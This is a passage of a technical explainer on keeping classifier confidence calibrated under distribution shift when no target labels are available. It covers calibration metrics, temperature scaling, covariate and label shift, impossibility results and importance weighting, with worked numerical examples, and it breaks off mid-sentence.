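# Keeping classifier confidence calibrated under distribution shift without target labels

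## What calibration means and how data can shift

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an X-ray image or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers give every class a probability, and the probability of the predicted class is the classifier's confidence. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A classifier learns from labelled examples drawn from a source distribution, but people use it on cases from a target distribution, which often differs because a hospital buys a new scanner or a model built in one country is used in another. Probabilities that were accurate on the source can then be far off on the target. Labels from the target would reveal the error and make it possible to correct, but they often arrive late or not at all, because a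 biopsy takes time and expert annotation costs money. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep confidence calibrated under this distribution shift without target labels.

*Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), traces the idea of calibration to weather forecasting and reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, 8 preceded rain, or 53%, so the forecaster had put those chances somewhat too low. It takes many forecasts to show such an error. Calibration matters because decisions rest on probability thresholds. If a false alarm does four times as much harm as a missed case, the way to minimize expected harm is to act only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. That rule works only if events given a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time.

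### Calibration with more than two classes

With two classes a single number describes the whole prediction. With three or more, the literature uses several definitions of different strength.

Top-label calibration concerns only the class with the highest probability. Among all inputs on which the classifier's confidence is *p*, a fraction *p* of its predictions must be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used this definition, as has most later work on neural networks. Class-wise calibration applies the same condition to each class's probability separately, even when it isn't the highest. For example, of all patients to whom a model gives a 10% chance of pneumonia, 10% must have pneumonia. Full calibration, or canonical calibration, concerns the entire list of probabilities at once. Among all inputs with the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the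 three classes must occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time.

A fully calibrated classifier also meets the two weaker definitions, but a classifier can meet both of those without being fully calibrated. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) constructed an example in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*. Their classifier makes six different predictions equally often, one for each way of assigning the probabilities 10%, 30% and 60% to three classes. When it predicts 60%, 10% and 30%, the classes actually occur 70%, 0% and 30% of the time. When it predicts 60%, 30% and 10%, they occur 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The other four predictions are off by similar amounts.

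The classifier's confidence is always 0.6, and its average accuracy over the six predictions is also 0.6, so it passes the top-label test. It also passes the class-wise test. In the two cases where it gives the first class 60%, that class occurs 70% and 50% of the time, which averages to 60%, and the errors for the other classes cancel in the same way. Yet none of the six predictions matches the true class probabilities. Such errors can matter for safety. A self-driving car that puts 0.9 on an empty road should behave differently depending on whether the remaining 0.1 belongs to a person or an animal, but top-label calibration ignores how the classifier divides that 0.1.

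Full calibration is the better guarantee, but Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, note that it becomes infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes, since hardly any two inputs receive the same list of probabilities. They also object to the usual top-label definition because it averages across predicted classes. Suppose a model tells every patient that their most likely disease has probability 0.6. For half the patients it predicts disease 1 and is right 20% of the time; for the other half it predicts disease 2 and is always right. Its average accuracy is 0.6, so the model passes the test even though its confidence is wrong for both groups. Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of this problem in a ResNet-50 image classifier. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched average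 confidence, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. They reserve the name "top-label" for a stricter definition that must hold separately for each predicted class, and call the usual one "confidence calibration". Most papers treat the two names as synonyms.

### Measuring miscalibration

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 metrics. The most common is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each bin:

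$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *M* the number of bins and *B<sub>m</sub>* the set of predictions in bin *m*. If a classifier makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.9 and gets 80% right, and makes 40 at confidence 0.6 and gets 55% right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.05. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

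The absolute value does not show the direction of the error. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) drops it to get a signed ECE, which is negative for a mostly overconfident classifier and positive for a mostly underconfident one. In the example it is −0.08. But opposite errors can cancel. If the 40 predictions at 0.6 were right 75% of the time, the signed ECE would be 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0, while the ordinary ECE would be 0.12. The paper reports both numbers, though it found that cancellation seldom matters in practice because most of its models erred in the same direction on nearly all predictions.

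The same cancellation makes the ordinary ECE depend on its bins. Putting all 100 predictions of the altered example into one wide bin lowers the ECE from 0.12 to 0. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured error, and gives an example in which two bins produce a value near zero although the true value is 1/2. With limited data, narrow bins can instead make the ECE too high. A single prediction at 0.7 is off by either 0.3 or 0.7, so a perfectly calibrated classifier with one such prediction per bin would have an average ECE of 0.42. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the least biased number of bins grows with the sample size.

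Newer estimators avoid bins. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a correction to the classifier's probabilities on part of the data and measures how much it improves them on the rest. On average, this estimate never exceeds the true calibration error, and it gets closer as the correction improves. Most experiments in this field still report binned ECE, so small differences between values mean little, and values from papers that use different bins are hard to compare.

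A second weakness of ECE, however the bins are chosen, is that a good score doesn't show that a classifier can tell one case from another. If 30% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a probability of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying who has it.

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, penalises such a model. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give its standard split:

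Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is how unpredictable the outcomes are if you know only their overall frequency. Resolution is how far the classifier separates cases with different outcome frequencies. Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so lower is better despite the name. In the first example above, the outcome is whether the prediction is right. Of the 100 predictions, 70 are right, so uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.7)² = 0.015. Reliability is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007. The Brier score is 0.21 − 0.015 + 0.007 = 0.202. A constant confidence of 0.7 would reduce both reliability and ECE to 0, the latter from 0.08, but resolution would also fall to 0, so the Brier score would worsen to 0.21.

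With several classes, the Brier score sums the squared differences over all of them. Silva Filho and colleagues use this sum, which ranges from 0 to 2, whereas Ovadia and colleagues divide it by the number of classes, so the scale varies between papers. A worse Brier score on the target does not by itself show that calibration has been lost, because a classifier's resolution usually falls on harder data and a change in class frequencies alters the uncertainty term.

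Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true class. With natural logarithms, it is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 2.3 for 0.1 and infinite for zero, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, so stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score. Neural networks commonly train on log loss, and most methods for correcting their probabilities afterwards use it too.

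### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a trained classifier's probabilities without retraining it. Its best-known form is temperature scaling, which works on the raw scores, or logits, that a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities:

1. Set aside labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Run the classifier on them and record the raw scores *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z<sub>K</sub>* for the *K* classes.
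3. Find the one positive number *T*, the temperature, that minimises the log loss of the probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$ on those examples.
4. From then on, divide all scores by *T* before converting them to probabilities.

With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>) = 0.88 at *T* = 1. Setting *T* = 2 reduces the difference to 1 and the probability to 0.73. If every held-out example had a score difference of 2 and the classifier were right on 73% of them, fitting would give *T* = 2, which lowers the log loss from 0.67 at *T* = 1 to 0.58.

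Dividing all scores by the same positive temperature *T* and converting them to probabilities preserves their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear adjustment of the scores has this property in general. A more flexible linear method such as matrix scaling, which multiplies the list of scores by a fitted matrix and adds an offset to each class, must sometimes change the prediction. The paper also shows that *T* is easy to fit and has a single best value as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on the held-out examples. If it makes none, which can happen when the held-out set is too small, log loss keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, and the classifier becomes completely certain of every prediction. Requiring *T* to be at least 1 prevents this. According to Mattei and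 Loureiro, the statistician D. R. Cox used the same one-parameter adjustment in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated.

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular in 2017. They found that the deep networks of the time were much worse calibrated than the small ones of a decade earlier, and usually overconfident. ECE was higher in deeper and wider networks. They argued that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce log loss further only by becoming more confident. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error. ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and from 5.48% to 1.86% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Matrix scaling instead raised ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%, because it had to fit about 10,000 parameters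 to 5,000 held-out images.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Lane cites later work in which newer architectures, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. The advantage of temperature scaling's single parameter has also shrunk. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of post-hoc methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and ranked them by how much they improved the Brier score. On problems with several classes, a form of matrix scaling with penalties suited to the number of samples and classes came first, while plain matrix scaling barely beat temperature scaling. The ranking of methods also depends on the metric. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites comparisons in which temperature scaling had better top-label calibration than vector scaling, which has separate parameters for each class, but worse class-wise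 calibration.

Guo and colleagues assumed that training, held-out and test data share one distribution, and *CalArena* does not test shift either. None of the four steps above involves the target distribution. The temperature corrects the overconfidence the classifier showed on the held-out examples, and Ovadia and colleagues found that this correction can fail when the data change.

Isotonic regression replaces the single temperature with a step function that maps old probabilities to new ones. Practitioners fit the function to held-out labels by least squares, requiring that it never decrease. With more than two classes, they usually fit one function per class and rescale the results to sum to one, which can change the predicted class.

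### Three kinds of shift

A distribution over inputs *x* and labels *y* factors into *p(x)p(y|x)*, the frequency of each input times the probability of each label given that input. It also factors into *p(y)p(x|y)*, the frequency of each class times the distribution of inputs within it. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while *p(y|x)* stays the same. A model that predicts heart disease might move to a hospital with older patients, where a person of a given age with given test results has the same risk as before. Calibration can still fail, because it depends on average accuracy over all inputs that receive the same probability. In Gupta and Ramdas's example, the model was right for 20% of one group of patients and 100% of the other, and its confidence of 0.6 was correct because the groups were equally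 large. If the first group grows to three quarters of all patients, accuracy at confidence 0.6 drops to 0.4, even though accuracy within each group is unchanged. Ovadia and colleagues also use "covariate shift" more loosely for blurred and otherwise corrupted images, where heavy blur can destroy the evidence for the label.

Label shift means that the classes change in frequency while the inputs within each class keep their distribution. Suppose a model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, is moved from general screening to a specialist clinic. The disease is far more common there, but diseased and healthy eyes each look the same as before. An ambiguous image now more often comes from a diseased eye, so the model's probabilities of disease are too low.

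Concept shift is a change in *p(y|x)*. A model might use test results on admission to predict a patient's probability of dying within a month. After the hospital introduces an effective new drug, patients with the same results die less often, and the model's predicted probabilities are too high. Label shift also changes *p(y|x)*, as the eye clinic example shows, so the term concept shift is most useful for changes in *p(y|x)* that changes in class frequencies do not explain.

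Real data rarely shifts in only one way. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers eight image tasks, four of which combine a change in class frequencies with some other change. In its chest X-ray data, the scanners, patient population and disease prevalence all differ between source and target. A method that corrects for only one kind of shift can therefore leave part of the error in place.

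### What data are available

Which remedies are possible depends on the data at hand, and three situations cover most of the literature.

In the most favourable case, both labelled source data and unlabelled target data are available. For example, a hospital that adopts a model has its own recent scans but no confirmed diagnoses for them. It can compare these with the source scans, estimate what has changed and adjust the model's probabilities, provided that its assumption about the kind of shift is right.

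In other cases, a developer may have labelled data from several domains, such as five hospitals, but none from the sixth, where the model will run. Comparing the five gives some indication of what varies between hospitals and what stays stable. How much that helps depends on whether the sixth differs from them in similar ways. Roschewitz and colleagues call it highly impractical to require several domains that reliably capture the shifts that will occur once a model is in use.

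In the hardest and perhaps most common case, the developer has a single labelled source and no information about the target. They can then change only the training, the number of networks or the post-hoc calibrator. Some methods also fit the calibrator on artificially distorted source images or on photographs unrelated to the task. The shift is still unseen, because none of those images comes from the target.

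## What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal about calibration

Unlabelled target data show which inputs the classifier now receives, but not how often it classifies them correctly. How much the data reveal about calibration depends on what we assume about the missing labels.

### Why a temperature fitted on source data fails

Suppose a classifier decides whether a scan shows a tumour, always with confidence 0.8. It is right on 95% of scans from new scanners and 65% of scans from old ones. Half the source scans come from each type, so overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.8. The classifier is therefore calibrated on the source data, and the best temperature is 1. At another hospital, only 10% of scans come from new scanners. Accuracy on each type of scan stays the same, but overall accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.68, while confidence stays at 0.8.

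With two classes, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, and a confidence of 0.68 corresponds to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.754, so the right temperature for the new hospital is 1.386/0.754, or about 1.84. A hospital with mostly new scanners would need a correction in the other direction.

| Share of scans from new scanners | Accuracy | Right temperature |
|---|---|---|
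| 50% (source) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 1.84 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.57 |

More source labels don't help, because log loss on the source is lowest at a temperature of 1 no matter how many labels there are. On scans from the hospital with few new scanners, log loss is 0.667 at a temperature of 1 and 0.627 at 1.84.

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, explain why post-hoc calibration on source data can fail under shift. It minimises the expected loss on the source, which under shift is a different function from the expected loss on the target. In their simulation, source and target inputs came from bell-shaped distributions of different shapes, while the relation between input and label stayed the same. They trained a small neural network on source data and corrected it with isotonic regression on held-out source data. Among inputs with a corrected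 probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70–80% were positive on the source, as they should be, but nearly 100% were positive on the target. The correction left the network worse calibrated on the target than before. On real data, a source-fitted temperature can also have almost no effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found this for models of satellite images under cloud cover, whose average ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

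Calibration fails in the scanner example because the classifier gives the same confidence to scans on which it is not equally reliable. If its confidence were 0.95 on scans from new scanners and 0.65 on scans from old ones, it would be calibrated on any mixture of the two. Pampari and Ermon likewise note that a classifier able to learn the true relation between input and label would be calibrated on both source and target. Temperature scaling can't give the two groups different confidence, because it uses only the scores. A temperature of 1.84 lowers confidence to 0.68 on every scan, which is far too low for new scanners and slightly too high for old ones.

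This hidden variation is called grouping loss. Under the Brier score, it is the average squared difference between each input's true probability and the mean true probability of all inputs with the same score. In the source half of the example it is 0.15² = 0.0225, although the ECE is zero. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimated a lower bound for it by dividing inputs of similar confidence into regions, based on the network's internal features, and comparing accuracy between regions. They tested 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most of the networks had a substantial amount on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in forms such as paintings, toys and tattoos. After isotonic regression, the ConvNeXt network was calibrated on average on ImageNet-R but remained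 strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another, so a different mixture of those images would upset its calibration again. The results also suggest that a check on source data can miss grouping loss, since the inputs that expose it may be rare or absent there.

### Why no method works for every shift

The new hospital can count its scanners without any labels. If it assumes that accuracy on each type of scan is unchanged, it can calculate that overall accuracy is 0.68 and set the temperature to 1.84. It has to look at the scans themselves because the classifier's confidence is still 0.8 on all of them.

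But unlabelled scans cannot confirm the assumption. Suppose the relation between image and diagnosis also differs at this hospital, so that the classifier is right on 85% of scans from old scanners. Overall accuracy is then 0.86 and the right temperature is 0.76. The scans are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the scans and the source data must choose the same temperature for both. That temperature will be wrong in at least one case.

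Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a formal version. Their paper is about language models that judge whether an answer is correct, but the proof holds for any classifier with two classes:

1. Let all target inputs be identical.
2. In target A, 1/4 of them are positive. In target B, 3/4 are.
3. The unlabelled data are the same for A and B, so a method reports the same probability *q* for both.
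4. Its calibration error is |*q* − 1/4| on A and |*q* − 3/4| on B. These add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4.

Suppose two target distributions, A and B, have the same distribution of inputs, but 1/4 of the inputs are positive in A and 3/4 are positive in B. Reporting a confidence of 1/2 gives an error of 1/4 on both, and any other answer gives a larger error on one of them. More unlabelled data cannot reduce this worst-case error, because A and B produce the same inputs. If none of the inputs were positive in A and all of them were in B, the smallest possible worst-case error would be 1/2.

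Knowing the frequency of positives in the target would not be enough to determine the calibration error either. In another construction by Afrin and Shihab, half the inputs have a predicted probability of 1/4 and half of 3/4. These probabilities are correct in one target, but in the other, 3/4 of the inputs with the low probability are positive and 1/4 of those with the high one. Half of all inputs are positive in both targets, yet the calibration error is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second. The frequency of positives gives only a lower limit, since the calibration error is at least the difference between that frequency and the average predicted probability.

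Unlabelled data must therefore be combined with an assumption about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs, one can determine the target accuracy of any classifier only if the assumption leaves a single possible value for the probability of each label given each target input. Covariate shift meets this condition for inputs that also occur in the source, because it assumes their label probabilities stay the same. Label shift also meets it, but instead assumes that the distribution of inputs given each label stays the same. The two assumptions generally give different answers, and the unlabelled data don't show which one applies.

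Suppose half of the source patients are ill, and a medical test is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. A patient who tests positive then has an 80% probability of being ill. In the target, 65% of patients test positive. Under covariate shift, the probability of illness given a positive result is still 80%. Under label shift, 75% of the target patients must be ill, because 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, and the probability rises to 0.60/0.65, or 92%. Both shifts produce the same 65% positive rate, so the unlabelled data cannot distinguish them.

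Even under covariate shift, unlabelled target data may not be enough to determine calibration. When source and target have no inputs in common, the covariate shift assumption does not constrain the target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents theorems showing that learning without target labels can fail badly even when covariate shift holds and a standard measure of the distance between the two input distributions is small.

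The same limit applies to conformal prediction, which replaces single probabilities with a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, proves that a method without target labels can guarantee this for every possible relation between inputs and labels only if its sets are nearly useless in the worst case. With ten classes and a 90% guarantee, they must then contain at least nine classes on average. One could do as well without looking at the input, by listing all ten classes 90% of the time and none otherwise. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a similar impossibility result for sets that must reach the chosen frequency within every class when inputs and labels shift together. Doula points out that some assumption is still needed, and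 that covariate shift and the other usual conditions are different choices of that assumption.

### When calibration survives covariate shift

The requirement of Garg and colleagues covers every possible classifier. Keeping one particular classifier calibrated takes less, because calibration depends only on averages over inputs with the same score. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, state exactly what it takes under covariate shift. Let *X* be the input, *Y* its label and *S* the list of probabilities that the classifier reports. The frequency of class *k* among inputs with score *s* is the same in source and target if and only if

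$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl[P(Y=k\mid X)\,\big|\,S=s\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\bigl[P(Y=k\mid X)\,\big|\,S=s\bigr]$$

The expectation consistency condition requires that inputs receiving the same score have the same average true probability of belonging to class *k* in the source and target domains. If this holds for every class and score, a classifier that is calibrated on the source is also calibrated on the target. For confidence alone, the quantity to average is the probability that the predicted class is correct.

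The proof takes one step. Among inputs with a given score, the frequency of a class is the average of their true probabilities for that class. The score adds no information, because the classifier computes it from the input. Under covariate shift each input has the same true probabilities in both domains, so the frequencies agree exactly when the averages do. The theorem nearly restates what it means for calibration to carry over, but it does show how much can change without harming calibration. In the scanner example, the average at confidence 0.8 is 0.80 in the source and 0.68 in the target, so the condition fails. If the classifier also made predictions at other confidence levels, the new hospital could see a tenth as many predictions at 0.8 and the classifier would still be calibrated at that level, provided that half of those scans came from new scanners and half from old ones.

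Dong and colleagues also construct a covariate shift that leaves the calibration error unchanged. Each input is a single number *x*, drawn from a bell curve centred on −0.5 in the source and on 0.5 in the target. The classifier gives class 1 a probability of 1 − *x*²/4, and the true probability is 1 − |*x*|/2. These formulas give valid probabilities only for *x* between −2 and 2. At both *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, the classifier reports 0.75 and the true probability is 0.5. Among inputs with this score, about 73% lie at −1 in the source and 27% in the target, but this difference does not affect the calibration error because the true probability is the same at both points.

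In this example, the classifier overstates the probability by 0.25 at that score in both domains. Replacing each reported probability *s* with 1 − √(1 − *s*) would calibrate it equally well on the source and the target. A calibrator fitted on source data can therefore still work under covariate shift. It fails when inputs with the same score have different true probabilities and their proportions change in a way that alters the average true probability at that score.

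The condition is hard to check in practice because it contains the true label probabilities. Dong and colleagues estimate these with an extra output layer trained on source labels, and turn the remaining difference between the two averages into a training loss. If that layer were exact on every input, its probabilities would already be calibrated in any mixture. But if the layer is wrong about the target inputs, the two averages can match even when the classifier is miscalibrated.

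### A case in which the shift determines the temperature

The right temperature can be computed under a sufficiently specific assumption. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives a formula for it in graph neural networks. These classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The important quantity is homophily, the share of links that join two nodes of the same class.

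Bahi's model has two equally common classes. A node's features consist of a signal, which points in opposite directions for the two classes, plus random noise. The classifier averages the features of a node's neighbours and applies a linear rule. Neighbours of the same class strengthen the signal and the others weaken it, so with homophily *h* the average signal is proportional to 2*h* − 1. The variance is proportional to 1 + 4*h*(1 − *h*)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the squared strength of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. The scores of the two classes then follow two bell curves of equal width. For such curves, a prediction with score difference *t* is right with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*κt*</sup>), where *κ* is a constant. A classifier calibrated on the source reports 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>). Dividing its scores by *T* = 1/*κ* therefore makes it exactly right at every confidence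 level. With homophily *h<sub>s</sub>* in the source and *h<sub>t</sub>* in the target,

$$\kappa=\frac{(2h_t-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\bigr)}{(2h_s-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\bigr)}$$

Suppose *ρ* = 1 and the source homophily is 0.8. If homophily falls to 0.7 in the target, *κ* is 0.59 and the right temperature is 1.68. Before this correction, predictions with a confidence of 0.88 are right only 77% of the time. If homophily rises to 0.9, the classifier becomes underconfident and the right temperature is 0.62. At 0.5, neighbours carry no information about the class, so *κ* is zero and no finite temperature is high enough to calibrate the classifier.

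This is a very special case, since the derivation requires bell-shaped noise, a linear classifier with optimal feature weights, nodes with many neighbours and a shift that affects all nodes equally. It also lies outside covariate shift, because lower homophily makes the same neighbourhood weaker evidence for a class. The formula works because the model specifies exactly how the label probabilities change. Bahi also derives a temperature for extra feature noise and calls this covariate shift, but such noise also changes the label probabilities for a given input. Above all, homophily depends on the labels, so a user without target labels must estimate it.

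In simulations built on the model, the predicted temperature had a correlation of 0.99 with the best temperature and differed from it by 0.11 on average. Bahi then added noise to the features of five real graphs. A single temperature fitted with target labels reduced ECE from 0.024–0.145 without correction to 0.007–0.024.

Finding that temperature without labels was much harder. In the model, knowing the target accuracy is enough, so Bahi's label-free method estimates accuracy and then picks the temperature at which average confidence equals the estimate. It makes two estimates and uses the lower one. One is the share of nodes whose confidence exceeds a threshold chosen on the source, a technique from Garg and colleagues. The other is how often predictions agree when the method slightly alters the features and links. On simulated shifts, this roughly halved the calibration error that remained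 after source-fitted temperature scaling, but on all five real graphs it gave a higher ECE than no correction. The worst result was on amazon-ratings, where the method estimated accuracy at 0.81 when it was 0.38, and ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.432.

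## Reweighting labelled source data when only the inputs change

The hospital with mostly old scanners could calculate its accuracy of 0.68 from its mix of scanners. Importance weighting extends this calculation to inputs that don't fall into a few distinct groups. It gives each labelled source example more weight the more common similar inputs are in the target, then fits the calibrator to the weighted examples.

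Let *p<sub>s</sub>(x)* and *p<sub>t</sub>(x)* be the densities of the inputs in source and target, and let *ℓ(x, y)* be the calibrator's loss on one example, such as the log loss at a given temperature. Under covariate shift, *p(y|x)* is the same in both distributions, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell(X,Y)]=\int\sum_y \ell(x,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,p_t(x)\,dx=\int\sum_y \ell(x,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,p_s(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)\,\ell(X,Y)]$$

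The middle step only multiplies and divides by *p<sub>s</sub>(x)*. The weight *w(x)* = *p<sub>t</sub>(x)*/*p<sub>s</sub>(x)* is the density ratio. The equation holds at every temperature, so the temperature with the lowest weighted loss on the source also has the lowest loss on the target. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the weighting of training losses to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Pampari and Ermon applied this weighting to the loss of post-hoc calibrators.

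In the scanner example, new scanners supply 50% of source scans and 10% of target scans, so their scans get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Scans from old scanners get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted accuracy on source scans is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.65 = 0.68, which equals the accuracy on target scans. Minimising the weighted log loss gives the correct temperature of 1.84.

The same weights work for other calibrators. In Pampari and Ermon's simulation, where unweighted isotonic regression had failed on the target, weighting it with the true density ratios gave almost the same probabilities as fitting it to target labels. But the weights are specific to one target. A third hospital with a different mix of scanners needs new ones, so weighting doesn't protect against an unseen shift.

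### Estimating the weights

Nobody knows the density of chest X-rays at a given hospital, but a classifier can estimate the ratio of two such densities. It learns to tell source inputs from target inputs, which takes no diagnoses, and Bayes' rule turns its output into a weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{P(\text{source}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{n_s}{n_t}$$

Here *n<sub>s</sub>* and *n<sub>t</sub>* are the numbers of source and target inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 source scans, 500 of them from old scanners, and 500 target scans, 450 of them from old scanners. A scan from an old scanner then comes from the target with probability 450/950, or about 0.47. The odds are 450/500, or 0.9, and multiplying by *n<sub>s</sub>*/*n<sub>t</sub>* = 1,000/500 gives the correct weight of 1.8.

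The weights depend directly on these probabilities, so the domain classifier must be calibrated too. If it were overconfident and output 0.8 for old scans, their weight would be 8. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, therefore apply temperature scaling to the domain classifier. This requires no target labels, because the domain of each input is known.

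The method has changed little since. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, trains a random forest to separate the two sets of inputs and applies the same correction for their sizes. It then clips the weights at their 5th and 95th percentiles.

### Missing inputs and large weights

Reweighting can't correct for inputs that the source data lacks. Suppose 10% of target scans come from new scanners, 70% from old ones and 20% from a third type that the source hospital never used. The first two types contribute 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.55 to the accuracy. The third could add anything from 0 to 0.2, so the true accuracy lies between 0.55 and 0.75, and source labels can't narrow that range.

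Inputs that are merely rare in the source cause a different problem, because the estimate then rests on a few heavily weighted examples. The effective sample size measures this. For *n* examples with weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

and it indicates roughly how many unweighted examples would give an equally precise average. In the scanner example, the mean weight is 1 and the mean squared weight is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.64, so the effective sample size is 1/1.64, or 61% of the data. A thousand labelled scans are worth about 610.

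If only 1% of source scans come from old scanners, while the target still has 90%, the weights become 90 for old scanners and 0.10 for new ones. The effective sample size falls to 1.2%, so a thousand labelled scans count as about 12. About ten old scans carry nine tenths of the weight, and the classifier might well get five or eight of those ten right. The estimated target accuracy would be 0.55 with five right and 0.82 with eight. If confidence were still 0.8 on every scan, the fitted temperature would be about 7.7 with five right and 0.93 with eight, against a correct value of 1.84.

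Pampari and Ermon express the same risk through a known bound on the variance of the weighted loss. The bound grows with the Rényi divergence, a measure of distance between the two input distributions. In one version, this quantity is the mean squared weight, which is 1.64 in the mild case and 81 in the severe one.

However, a high effective sample size does not prove that reweighting is safe. If the source had no scans from old scanners, every source scan would have the same weight and the effective sample size would be 100%, even though old scanners produce nine tenths of the target hospital's scans.

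Large weights become more likely as inputs gain dimensions. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) ran a simulation with three features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the source and concentrated towards 1 in the target. The true weight is 8 times the product of the three features, which makes the effective sample size (3/4)³, or 42%, of the actual sample size. With ten such features it would be 6%, and with twenty 0.3%. Images have thousands of pixels, so weighting in the original input space is usually hopeless for them.

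Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that reducing the number of dimensions can raise the effective sample size, and recommend doing so before weighting. But this may discard information that the correction needs. If the reduced features omit the type of scanner, source and target look identical and every weight is 1. The effective sample size then equals the actual sample size, but the estimated accuracy is back at 0.80. The correction fails because the covariate shift assumption has to hold for the remaining features, and here the same features go with different accuracy in the two hospitals.

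Gupta and colleagues found that weighting improved calibration on a problem with three features. Their random forest had an ECE of 0.023 on the target. They sorted its scores into ten equally filled bins and replaced each score with the frequency of positives in that bin among 7,840 labelled source examples, which raised ECE to 0.047. When they weighted the source examples, using weights estimated from 2,000 unlabelled examples per domain, ECE fell to 0.017. An apparently natural alternative way of normalising the weights within each bin gave about 0.05.

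They also prove a guarantee for this method. If the weights are known and lie between *L* and *U*, then with probability at least 1 − *α* the error in every one of *B* bins is at most

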